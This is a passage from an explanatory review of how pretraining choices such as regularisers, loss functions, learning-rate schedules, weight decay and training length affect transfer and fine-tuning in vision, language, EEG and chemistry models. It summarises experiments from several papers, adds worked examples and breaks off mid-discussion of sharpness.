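- The recipe left out the *scale parameter* of batch normalisation, a step that standardises each feature across a batch of images. With the parameter, the network can stretch or shrink the feature again afterwards.

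They started from the usual recipe and undid these choices one after another. ImageNet accuracy changed by less than one point in each network. With frozen features, average transfer accuracy changed by about as much as it differed between the worst and best networks on ImageNet when trained with the better settings. A developer who picked the recipe by ImageNet accuracy would have gained very little ImageNet accuracy and, for frozen features, lost roughly the whole transfer benefit of picking a better architecture.

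Developers had a reason to use these techniques. In a separate run, label smoothing, dropout and an auxiliary head together raised the ImageNet accuracy of Inception-ResNet v2 from 80.3% to 81.4%.

Training time doesn't explain why the regularisers hurt transfer. Kornblith and colleagues tested checkpoints of Inception v4 from every twelfth epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Networks with more of the regularisers tended to transfer better at an earlier checkpoint than at the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy. But on most datasets, the best checkpoint without the regularisers beat every checkpoint with them. Not all regularisation is harmful. Removing weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, substantially lowered accuracy on ImageNet and on every transfer dataset except FGVC Aircraft.

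The four settings mattered much less after fine-tuning. Label smoothing still hurt slightly. Dropout and the auxiliary head sometimes helped, but only when they were also used during fine-tuning, so they may have improved the fine-tuning itself rather than the pretrained weights.

### Nine training objectives

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, extended the test to nine training objectives, the quantities a model is trained to minimise. They tuned each objective's settings on held-out ImageNet photographs, then used each objective to train a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet eight times. They tested transfer on eight of the 12 datasets from the earlier comparison.

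The baseline was softmax cross-entropy, the standard objective, which converts the network's class scores into probabilities and applies the cross-entropy loss. Cosine softmax does the same but computes each score from the angle between the image's feature vector and a vector representing the class. Squared error pushes the true class's score towards a fixed value and the other scores towards zero. The table gives percentage accuracies for these three objectives and label smoothing.

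| Objective | ImageNet | Stanford Cars, frozen features | Stanford Cars, fine-tuned | Eight datasets, fine-tuned (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 60.3 | 91.3 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 54.8 | 91.2 | 86.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 36.7 | 91.3 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 15.3 | 91.4 | 85.6 |

Every alternative loss except squared error beat softmax on ImageNet by a statistically significant margin. But when a linear classifier was trained on the frozen features, softmax came first or tied for first on seven of the eight datasets. Networks with the same ImageNet accuracy could also differ widely in transfer performance. Cosine softmax and sigmoid cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, both reached 77.9% on ImageNet, but the frozen features from sigmoid cross-entropy scored 56.1% on Stanford Cars, almost 20 points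 higher than those from cosine softmax.

The pattern held for a second architecture, Inception v3, where cosine softmax raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.6% to 78.9% but lowered accuracy on Stanford Cars from 64.4% to 38.0%. It also held on a test of 22,431 chest X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. Features from standard softmax detected four of five conditions significantly better than all the others and tied for first on the fifth.

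After fine-tuning, the best objective beat softmax by an average of 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The other objectives' ImageNet gains over softmax, up to 0.9 points, had not carried over, but most of the harm from their less useful features had not either. The clearest exception was SUN397, a dataset of scene photographs, where cosine softmax scored 56.9% after fine-tuning and ordinary softmax scored 63.4%. This dataset accounts for most of the difference between their averages.

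### Class separation

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues explain the loss of transfer by class separation, which is how tightly a network groups images of one class relative to the spread of all images. They measure the distance between two images as one minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors, and define an index:

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

Here d_within is the average distance between two images of the same class, and d_total is the average distance between any two images. Both averages include each image paired with itself. If all classes are the same size and every feature vector has length 1, R² is also the share of total variance that lies between classes.

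In a small example, two classes have two images each, and every feature vector has length 1. The vectors of the first class point at 0° and 40°, and those of the second at 90° and 130°. The two images in each class are 1 − cos 40° = 0.234 apart, and each is at distance zero from itself, so the average within-class distance, d_within, is 0.117. The average distance over all 16 pairs, d_total, is 0.558, so R² is 1 − 0.117/0.558 = 0.79.

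If each class narrows from 40° to 20° around the same centre, the vectors point at 10° and 30°, and at 100° and 120°. R² rises to 0.94, and the two classes are easier to tell apart. But the distance between the two images within each class falls from 0.234 to 0.060. If the first class is "sports car" and the later task is to distinguish two models of sports car, the difference that the new classifier must use is about a quarter of its former size. Larger weights can magnify this difference, but they also magnify any noise in the same direction.

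In the trained networks, class separation (R²) was 0.35 for softmax, 0.42 for label smoothing, 0.64 for cosine softmax and 0.85 for squared error. All eight alternatives to softmax separated the classes more. Across the nine objectives, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy with frozen features was −0.93.

*Label Smoothing++* (2025) illustrates another way label smoothing may lose information. In its plots of features for small pictures of clothing, label smoothing makes each class compact and places all the classes at equal distances from one another, so the distances no longer reflect which classes resemble each other.

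The nine objectives differ in many ways besides class separation, so the correlation alone does not establish the cause. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues therefore varied only the temperature of cosine softmax, the number that divides each cosine before the scores are turned into probabilities. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and an image's features are at right angles to the vectors of all the wrong classes. To give the true class a probability of 99%, the network needs a cosine of 0.12 (an angle of about 83°) at a temperature of 0.01, but 0.92 (about 23°) at a temperature of 0.08. A higher temperature therefore forces the features of images in the same class much closer to a common direction.

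| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy (%) | R² | Stanford Cars, frozen (%) | Flowers, frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 62.9 | 93.6 |
| 0.02 | 77.0 | 0.358 | 58.5 | 91.2 |
| 0.04 | 77.6 | 0.562 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| 0.06 | 77.5 | 0.693 | 33.3 | 72.7 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 25.7 | 63.2 |

Between temperatures of 0.04 and 0.08, ImageNet accuracy barely changes, but accuracy on Stanford Cars falls by more than 19 points, a loss that the pretraining score alone would not reveal. The network with the lowest ImageNet accuracy in the table has the best features for both transfer tasks. At a temperature of 0.02, cosine softmax matches ordinary softmax on ImageNet (77.0%), nearly matches it in class separation (0.358 against 0.349), and comes within two points of it on Stanford Cars. This would be expected if class separation, rather than something peculiar to each objective, causes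 most of the loss in transfer accuracy.

Some methods raise ImageNet accuracy with little effect on class separation. The augmentation method AutoAugment raised the accuracy of the softmax networks from 77.0% to 77.7%, while R², the measure of class separation, only rose from 0.349 to 0.353. Augmentation also added to the gain from a better objective. Combining two of the alternative objectives or regularisers brought no meaningful further gain, which suggests that they all work in much the same way. With cosine softmax and two kinds of augmentation, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues reached 79.1% on ImageNet, the best published result at the time for an unmodified ResNet-50 under standard test conditions. That network's frozen features probably transferred poorly, since AutoAugment also barely reduced the class separation of cosine softmax (0.641 to 0.632).

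### Why fine-tuning removes most of the harm

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues compared the hidden layers of 18 networks, two for each objective, to find out where in the network the objectives make a difference. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely two layers match in which images they represent as similar. Most layers were highly similar whatever the objective, and consistent differences appeared only in about the last third of the network.

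The share of active features followed the same pattern. In the last hidden layer, 92.8% of features were non-zero in the softmax networks, compared with less than 25% in the networks trained with cosine softmax or squared error. The share differed little between objectives in earlier layers.

Fixed-feature transfer uses the last hidden layer, where the damage is greatest, whereas fine-tuning substantially changes the late layers. The harm therefore matters most to people who use a pretrained network without fine-tuning it, for example because they have few labelled images or want one set of features for many tasks.

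### Tasks that share classes with the pretraining data

Oxford-IIIT Pets, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, was the exception among the eight datasets. With frozen features, label smoothing raised accuracy on Pets from 92.0% to 92.9%. Tight groups are an advantage when the new task requires the same distinctions as the old one, and 25 of the breeds correspond directly to ImageNet classes, whereas none of the classes in Stanford Cars do. Simply translating an ImageNet classifier's answers into the new task's classes gives 71.2% accuracy on Pets and 4.0% on Stanford Cars.

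Kornblith, Chen and colleagues tested this directly by replacing each network's last layer with one trained to recognise the same 1,000 ImageNet classes from 40,000 photographs not used in pretraining. The softmax features, which were the best for most other tasks, were the worst for this one, and features with greater class separation did substantially better. The alternative objectives also gave slightly higher accuracy in nearly all tests on unusual images of ImageNet classes, such as sketches. The networks had therefore become specialised in the ImageNet classes rather than overfitted to the training photographs.

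Abnar and colleagues obtained what looks like the opposite result for one of the nine techniques, a stronger weight penalty on the head, the last layer, which produces the class scores. The penalty had raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy to 77.7% but lowered its frozen-feature accuracy on Stanford Cars from 60.3% to 50.3%. Abnar and colleagues pretrained a Vision Transformer on JFT, the Google dataset with 18,000 classes, and varied the weight decay of the head while keeping it fixed in the other layers. As they increased it, upstream accuracy rose at first and then fell. The best value for downstream tasks was usually higher than the best value for upstream accuracy, so over part of the range, increasing the weight decay improved some downstream tasks while lowering upstream accuracy.

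Lowering the head's learning rate, so that the head changed more slowly than the rest of the network, had a similar effect. Upstream accuracy fell, and accuracy on several downstream tasks stayed the same or rose. The best settings differed from task to task, and weight decay had its strongest effect when the new classifier had only one training image per class.

Abnar and colleagues suggest that both changes move information out of the head and into the layers just below it. A head with small weights, or one that learns slowly, can contribute less to telling classes apart, so the layers below have to contribute more. Frozen-feature transfer discards the head but keeps those layers. To support this explanation, they measured the size of the weights and the margin at each layer. The margin is the gap between the score of the true class and the highest score of any other class. As head weight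 decay increased, the weights and the margin shrank in the head and grew just below it, while the early layers hardly changed. These measurements are indirect signs of where a network stores information, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues propose that the two results differ because the large pretraining dataset shares classes with the downstream tasks. If so, keeping information about the upstream classes in the frozen layers would help on those tasks. Abnar and colleagues also found that the best weight decay was higher for tasks on which performance correlated more closely with upstream performance, which fits this explanation. It is still a hypothesis, since the experiments also differ in architecture and dataset size. A good test would be to repeat the weight-decay experiment after removing the shared classes from the pretraining data.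 If the hypothesis is right, the trade-off may be milder for today's large models than for a ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 classes, because a dataset with many more classes requires the network to keep more distinctions.

### Contrastive training

Self-supervised contrastive training also keeps variation within a class. It trains a network to give similar features to distorted copies of one photograph and different features to other photographs. Supervised contrastive training also gives similar features to photographs with the same label. Islam, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared these methods, and combinations of them, with ordinary cross-entropy training in *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning*. They pretrained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and tested them on 12 datasets that included satellite images, handwritten characters, skin lesions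 and sketches.

With frozen features, every contrastive method beat cross-entropy on average, including the purely self-supervised network, whose ImageNet accuracy was 66.1%, against 76.6% for cross-entropy. The best method, which combined the supervised and self-supervised contrastive losses, beat cross-entropy by 5.63 points. Its advantage shrank to 0.43 points after fine-tuning on the full datasets, and to 1.48 points after fine-tuning on 1,000 images per dataset.

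Islam and colleagues attribute the advantage to greater variation within each class, and their plots of the features show looser groups. But contrastive training also uses stronger image distortions. These explain little of the advantage, since giving the cross-entropy network most of the same distortions raised its average by only 0.24 points. Contrastive training also places a small extra network between the features and the loss, which the tester removes before transfer. Removing it could help for the same reason that an earlier layer sometimes transfers better than the last one, and the comparison does not isolate that effect.

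The best combined network scored 77.1% on ImageNet, half a point more than cross-entropy, so better transfer does not have to lower the pretraining score. But when Islam and colleagues varied the weight of the self-supervised loss combined with cross-entropy, ImageNet accuracy peaked at a weight of 1 and average transfer accuracy at a weight of 2. Above 2, transfer gradually got worse. Spreading out each class helps only up to a point, presumably because some of the variation, such as differences in lighting, does not help with any of the new tasks.

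### Neural collapse

Class separation reaches its maximum in neural collapse, a state that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties. The features of each class gather around a single point. These points are equally spaced and as far apart as possible. The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's point, and the network assigns each image to the class with the nearest point. In complete collapse, R² equals 1, and the features contain no information about an image beyond its class.

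Ordinary training may stop well short of complete collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse within the standard number of training steps for a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and a BERT language model on two text datasets. In the softmax networks of Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, class separation on the training images peaked at epoch 32 and then declined. In their experiments, partial tightening of the classes harmed transfer long before complete collapse.

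Harun and colleagues tried to improve transfer by reducing collapse. They pretrained three networks on 100 ImageNet classes and added a term to the loss that pushes neighbouring feature vectors apart. They also replaced batch normalisation with a method that does not depend on the other images in the batch, and added two layers before the classifier, leaving those layers out for transfer. In the table, NC1 is the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them, so a higher value means less collapse. Transfer error is the average over eight datasets with frozen features.

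| Network | Pretraining error (%), ordinary → modified | NC1, ordinary → modified | Transfer error (%), ordinary → modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 12.2 → 12.6 | 0.77 → 2.18 | 49.5 → 41.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 15.4 → 16.1 | 1.11 → 1.76 | 49.4 → 47.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | 31.8 → 32.0 | 2.47 → 5.77 | 52.7 → 52.6 |

All three networks became slightly worse at the pretraining task. VGG17 transferred much better and ResNet-18 somewhat better, but the small Vision Transformer gained almost nothing, although its NC1 more than doubled. The Vision Transformer had initially shown the least collapse, so collapse may have done little harm to its transfer performance.

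Even the large gain in VGG17 may not come from reduced collapse alone. When Harun and colleagues restored batch normalisation and kept their other changes, transfer error rose by 10.1 points, while pretraining error barely changed. Collapse increased too, but they note that batch normalisation could also harm transfer because it depends on batch statistics, which differ between the pretraining images and the new ones.

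Across the layers of VGG17, stronger collapse went with worse transfer (a correlation of −0.60) but better detection of images from unfamiliar classes (0.77). A developer may therefore want tightly grouped features in a system that needs to reject such images, but should avoid them when building general-purpose features.

*When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) summarises two earlier results on collapse and transfer. A 2022 result showed that collapse extends to new classes, which would help to explain why pretrained networks transfer at all, and a 2023 result showed that partly preventing collapse during pretraining improves transfer. The two results are compatible if one distinguishes collapse on the new task's classes from collapse on the pretraining classes. Tight groups for the new task's classes are useful, but tight groups for the pretraining classes are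 harmful when the new task has to divide those classes further.

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, make the distinction more precise by considering the direction of the variation. To tell two classes apart, only the variation along the line between their centres matters. They divide the variance of a class along that line by the squared distance between the centres:

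Ṽ = σ² / d²

Suppose the centres are 10 units apart, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 along the line between them and of 5 in each of eight other directions. The total variance of each class is 1 + 8 · 25 = 201. The older measure adds the total variances of both classes and divides by the squared distance, which gives 402/100 = 4.02, so the classes appear to overlap heavily. The directional measure gives 1/100 = 0.01. If the centres are known exactly, the chance of mistaking an image of one class for the other is at most four times this value, or 4%.

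Luthra and colleagues found that the directional measure falls sharply during self-supervised pretraining even when total variation within classes remains large. The same features can then serve several tasks, each relying on a different direction. R² adds up the variation in all directions, so it cannot distinguish differences that a later task will need from those that no task will use. That probably explains why Islam and colleagues found that more variation within classes helped only up to a point. The directional measure avoids this problem but requires labelled examples of the downstream classes, so developers cannot compute it from the pretraining data alone.

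## Controlled experiments on language models and other sequence models

In the vision experiments, fine-tuning undid most of the harm from choosing training settings by ImageNet accuracy. Developers nearly always fine-tune language models before release, but this doesn't always undo the harm from pretraining choices. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 varied the length of pretraining, the learning rate (the size of the steps the optimiser takes) and the strength of weight decay. In each case, some models that looked better after pretraining did worse after fine-tuning.

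### Longer pretraining

A well-known rule of thumb from 2022 is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter to get the best model from a fixed amount of compute. Developers now use far more tokens than that, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra tokens still improve performance after post-training.

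Researchers took public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter predecessor of Olmo 3, from different points in a run of 3 trillion tokens and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. They searched for the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged the results of three fine-tuning runs. The base model improved on every task until the end of pretraining. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token model on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge answers to instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed no better than the model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many.

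The results were more mixed when Springer and colleagues trained the same checkpoints to answer questions about images. Scores on the image task kept rising with longer pretraining, but the later checkpoints lost more of their existing abilities. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, they lost so much that they ended up worse than earlier checkpoints.

The size of the drop is uncertain. All the checkpoints come from one pretraining run, and Heineman and colleagues found that ARC Challenge scores can vary by 1.7 points among the last checkpoints of a model this size. But the decline appeared on several benchmarks and with two instruction datasets, so a single noisy score could not explain it.

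Springer and colleagues found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is some reassurance for developers of larger models, but perhaps not much, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for this model, compared with about 3,000 for the small one. The small model's decline began at roughly 2.5 trillion tokens. Whether that threshold grows in proportion to model size is an open question, but if it does, a 7-billion-parameter model would not reach it until about 17.5 trillion tokens.

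### Growing sensitivity to changes in the weights

Springer and colleagues call the decline "catastrophic overtraining" and attribute it to the weights becoming more sensitive to change. Post-training changes the weights, and any change can damage abilities the model gained in pretraining. They claim that a change of the same size does more damage after longer pretraining.

To test this without the complications of fine-tuning, they added random noise to the weights of small models:

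θ' = θ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, γ²Σ)

Here θ stands for the pretrained weights and ε for the noise. The matrix Σ scales the noise on each weight in proportion to the spread of its starting values, and γ sets the overall strength. They measured the damage by perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) on web text. For any fixed γ, the noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer.

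The result after noise depends on two opposing trends. The invented numbers below show how they combine:

| Pretraining tokens (billions) | Perplexity before noise | Increase caused by noise | Perplexity after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| 32 | 26 | 3 | 29 |
| 64 | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| 128 | 23 | 11 | 34 |

The base model improves in every row, but each doubling of the data helps less, while the damage from noise keeps growing. Perplexity after noise therefore follows a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point here at 32 billion tokens. Stronger noise moves that point earlier. Weak noise may move it past the end of training, so the developer never sees the model get worse.

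Springer and colleagues repeated the test with fine-tuning instead of random noise, using a 30-million-parameter model and six datasets of mathematics, code, question answering and text classification. With a fixed learning rate, they found the same U-shaped curve for web-text perplexity, and performance began to worsen earlier at higher learning rates.

In practice, though, developers choose the fine-tuning learning rate that works best on the new task instead of keeping it fixed. When Springer and colleagues tuned the rate this way, enough pretraining still worsened web-text perplexity for four of the six fine-tuning datasets, and worsened performance on the fine-tuning task itself for two. A lower learning rate protects old abilities by changing the weights less, but the model may then learn too little of the new task. Whether a decline appears depends on how quickly the best learning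 rate falls as pretraining gets longer. If it falls fast enough, both old and new abilities keep improving. Springer and colleagues also derive the U-shaped curve mathematically for a simple linear network.

### The learning rate at the end of pretraining

The OLMo-1B comparison has a confound. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, so a later checkpoint has both seen more tokens and reached a lower learning rate. Either difference could make its weights more sensitive. Springer and colleagues removed this confound by training small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each in a separate run that ended at a learning rate of zero. Sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens.

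Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, nevertheless argue that the falling learning rate is the main cause. Their argument rests on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. A model with a single weight w shows why the two are related. Let the loss be ½hw², where h is the sharpness. With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent changes the weight to

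w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

With learning rate η and sharpness h, the weight moves towards the minimum at zero only if ηh is less than 2. If the sharpness is above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the optimiser leaves the valley. A high learning rate therefore keeps the optimiser out of sharp valleys, and halving the rate doubles the maximum sharpness at which it can settle. In many neural networks, sharpness rises during training until it reaches this limit and then stays close to it. Rofin and colleagues note that nobody has proved this for language models, whose optimisers adapt the step size for each weight.

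The best evidence from Rofin and colleagues comes from SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers used an unusual schedule that held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose sharply once the rate began to fall. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM3, the loss of general abilities also jumped at that point. If the number of tokens were the only cause, one would expect that loss to rise steadily throughout pretraining.

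The researchers describe this evidence as correlational. They also measured how far scores dropped during fine-tuning rather than the final scores. A model that starts with a higher score can lose more and still finish ahead, so a bigger drop after the rate falls does not by itself show overtraining. They also leave out performance on unseen examples of the fine-tuning task.

The small runs by Springer and colleagues do not fit this account easily, because they all ended at the same learning rate, yet the longer ones were more sensitive. The two findings may be compatible, since a longer run that decays to zero also spends more steps at very low learning rates, which gives sharpness more time to grow. Both the number of tokens and the schedule could then matter, with the schedule determining how much of the sensitivity appears and when.

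Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at several learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. Models fine-tuned at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities. The researchers recommend using the lowest learning rate that still gives good results on the new task.

### Pretraining without learning-rate decay

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested whether lowering the learning rate during pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune. They used models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, pretrained on 350 billion and 500 billion tokens. One version of each model kept a constant learning rate after a short warm-up, while six others lowered it along different curves, either to 10% of the maximum or to zero. They then fine-tuned every version on the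 same data, with the same search for the best fine-tuning learning rate.

The "best with decay" rows below take the best result in each column, so the figures in one row can come from different schedules.

| Model | Schedule | Validation loss | Base tasks, average (%) | After SFT, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | No decay | 2.431 | 58.0 | 54.4 |
| 1B | Best with decay | 2.360 | 59.7 | 54.1 |
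| 8B | No decay | 2.119 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| 8B | Best with decay | 1.992 | 67.1 | 53.9 |

Without decay, the 8-billion-parameter model's loss was 0.127 higher, so it typically gave the correct token about 12% less probability. Its average on the base tasks was 0.8 points lower. Anyone choosing by either measure would have rejected it, yet after SFT it was 1.1 points ahead of the best alternative. For the smaller model, the lead after SFT was 0.3 points.

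These gaps are small, and Yano and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, but their full results give some idea of the noise. Two of the 1-billion-parameter models followed almost the same schedule, a cosine curve ending at 10% of the maximum learning rate in one and at zero in the other. Their losses were 2.379 and 2.376, but their averages on the base tasks were 59.6 and 57.2. Nearly all of that difference came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, on which they scored 66.5 and 50.7. If models this similar can differ by 2.4 points, the deficits of 1.7 and 0.8 points on the base tasks are weak evidence of a real difference. The loss varied much less. It was between 2.360 and 2.380 for all six small models with decay, well below the 2.431 for the model without decay.

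After SFT, the six small models with decay scored between 53.1 and 54.1, so a lead of 0.3 over the best of them could easily be due to chance. The larger model's 1.1-point lead is greater than the whole spread among the six models it was compared with, which scored between 53.1 and 53.9.

The better evidence is that the result recurred in four more comparisons by Yano and colleagues. Two added a further pretraining stage on selected data, one at each model size. Another trained the small model on 2 trillion tokens, and the last combined this longer run with the extra stage. The models that never lowered the learning rate came first after SFT every time, by 0.7 to 1.4 points. With seven or eight schedules in each comparison, that schedule would come first in all six by luck less than once in 100,000 tries if the comparisons were independent. They are not fully independent, but luck is still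 an unlikely explanation.

The results behind the average differ widely between tasks. In the first experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model without decay led the best alternative by 1.9 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and by 1.3 on AlpacaEval. It was 0.1 points behind on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. With the extra pretraining stage, its lead came entirely from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. On the other six tests, it averaged 43.0, slightly below the 43.5 of the best model with decay. Keeping the learning rate high seems to help after SFT, but not on every task.

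The same tables contain a hint of overtraining that Yano and colleagues do not discuss. When pretraining increased from 350 billion to 2 trillion tokens, all seven versions of the 1-billion-parameter model improved on the base tasks. After SFT, however, all seven scored lower on TruthfulQA and MMLU than their counterparts with shorter pretraining. The version without decay fell from 43.4 to 38.7 on TruthfulQA and from 35.9 to 34.5 on MMLU, so a falling learning rate cannot be the only cause. The comparison is loose because the longer runs also used larger batches. The pattern was also mixed when the models went through the extra pretraining stage.

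### Weight decay

In AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, weight decay shrinks every weight at each training step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a constant λ. At a learning rate of 0.0004, the common default of λ = 0.1 removes 0.004% of each weight per step, and λ = 1 removes 0.04%.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, studied how λ during pretraining affects later fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models of two designs, Llama-2 and OLMo-2, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on twelve tasks. Six tasks required step-by-step reasoning, five tested language understanding and common sense, and one trained the model to avoid harmful answers. The table gives the best values of λ they found for pretraining loss and for the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

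| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the value of λ with the lowest pretraining loss was lower than the best value for fine-tuning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, both measures picked λ = 1.0. Han and colleagues tried only three values at that size (0, 0.1 and 1.0), so this match is weak evidence that the conflict disappears in larger models. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, 0.5 gave the lowest pretraining loss and 1.0 was best for fine-tuning. If they had tried only the same three values on that model, both measures would have picked 1.0, provided it had a lower pretraining loss than 0.1.

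The conflict between pretraining metrics and performance after fine-tuning is clearest in the OLMo-2 models trained on 140 tokens per parameter. As weight decay (λ) increased from 0.1 to 0.3 to 1.0, pretraining loss rose from 2.6088 to 2.6208 to 2.7064, and average accuracy on common-sense benchmarks before fine-tuning fell from 61% to 60% to 56%. But after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, the λ = 0.3 model did best, and the λ = 0.1 model, which a developer would have picked using either the loss or the base-model benchmarks, did worst.

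The model with λ = 0.1 came from another project's pretraining run, so it may have differed in something besides weight decay, but the broader finding does not depend on that model. Han and colleagues varied the pretraining learning rate together with weight decay for the OLMo-2 models at 20 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned the resulting models on all six reasoning tasks. They also fine-tuned four of their models on two datasets with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and fine-tuning weight decay, for a total of 216 runs. Higher pretraining weight decay gave better results in both sets of tests, including when each model had its own best fine-tuning settings.

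Pretraining loss is still somewhat useful for choosing λ. Very high values of λ damaged both measures, and lower loss generally went with better results after fine-tuning. The loss was a poor guide mainly among the good candidates, which are the ones a developer has to choose between. Han and colleagues expect the balance to change for very large models or much longer training, where the benefit of a lower loss may outweigh that of easier fine-tuning. Abnar and colleagues had found a similar conflict in vision when they varied weight decay on the last layer.

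### Text encoders

Encoders are language models that read a whole passage at once, and developers use them to classify or search text. They are pretrained to fill in hidden tokens. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) trained encoders of 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 8.8 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned checkpoints saved along the way. Accuracy on language-understanding tasks levelled off after 1 to 2 trillion tokens, and search performance did not improve significantly after the first checkpoint they tested, at 275 billion. The pretraining loss kept falling throughout. Performance saturated without clearly declining, but a developer who watched only the loss would have paid to train on several trillion tokens that brought no benefit.

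Park and colleagues ran the same kind of test on SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter generative model. They instruction-tuned its checkpoints on multiple-choice questions, and the results kept improving with longer pretraining, whereas the larger encoder's results levelled off on the same test. This is evidence against a general rule that long pretraining harms small language models, although answering multiple-choice questions is a narrower task than following the open-ended instructions on which OLMo-1B declined.

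Their experiments also show that short training runs can be misleading. Earlier studies, which trained on 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, had concluded that larger encoders should have more of their tokens hidden during pretraining. Park and colleagues trained until performance levelled off and found that hiding fewer tokens was better for classification at every model size, while hiding half of them was best for search. They think the earlier comparisons favoured the settings with which models learned fastest. Pretraining loss could not have shown which setting was better, because hiding fewer tokens makes each hidden token easier to guess, whatever the model has learned.

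### Brain recordings and molecules

*LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes models trained with the same fill-in-the-gap method on electroencephalography (EEG) data, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Between the 29th and 49th passes through the data, the pretraining loss of a 46-million-parameter model fell from 6.214 to 6.079. Its average accuracy after fine-tuning on 23 tasks, such as recognising sleep stages, also fell, from 59.05% to 57.07%.

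The researchers picked the earlier checkpoint because it had the highest average on those same tasks, so luck probably accounts for part of the two-point drop. But the average for a model trained on a larger collection also dropped about two points as its loss fell, with declines on 16 of the 23 tasks. The learning rate also fell during these runs, so they do not show whether the extra training or the lower rate caused the declines.

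*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* avoids that problem because its models kept a constant learning rate after warm-up. The experiment on training length used a model with 4.87 million parameters that made four passes through 42.4 billion tokens of molecules written as text. The researchers tested 17 checkpoints on 36 tasks, such as predicting a molecule's energy. The loss on held-out molecules fell throughout training. Results after fine-tuning soon levelled off, while results with frozen features tended to get worse, and the best averages came before the end of the first pass. On 26 of the 36 tasks, a lower pretraining loss was associated with worse results from the frozen features.

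Making the model larger had a different effect. In the chemical experiments, larger models had lower loss and generally transferred better, both with frozen features and after fine-tuning. On all three EEG collections, the 369-million-parameter model beat the 5.8-million-parameter one by 1.6 to 2.7 points after fine-tuning. Pretraining loss may therefore be a safer guide for choosing a model's size than for deciding how long to train it. In the vision experiments of Abnar and colleagues, by contrast, changing the model size, data or training length moved the results along the same curve.

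Improvements to the architecture can also improve both loss and benchmark scores. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) changed how a Transformer combines and rescales the signals passing between its layers, so that very deep networks would train reliably. Their design had lower perplexity and higher benchmark scores than the standard one, including a 16.5% gain in mathematics and code. It also tolerates a higher learning rate, which may account for some of the improvement. This result fits Hugging Face's advice that loss is often good enough for choosing an architecture.

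### Sharpness and other explanations

Springer and colleagues write about sensitivity, and Rofin and Yano and their colleagues write about sharpness, but these are largely the same property. Suppose one adds independent noise with variance σ² to every weight of a model. If the noise is small, the average rise in loss is approximately

½ σ² · Tr(H)

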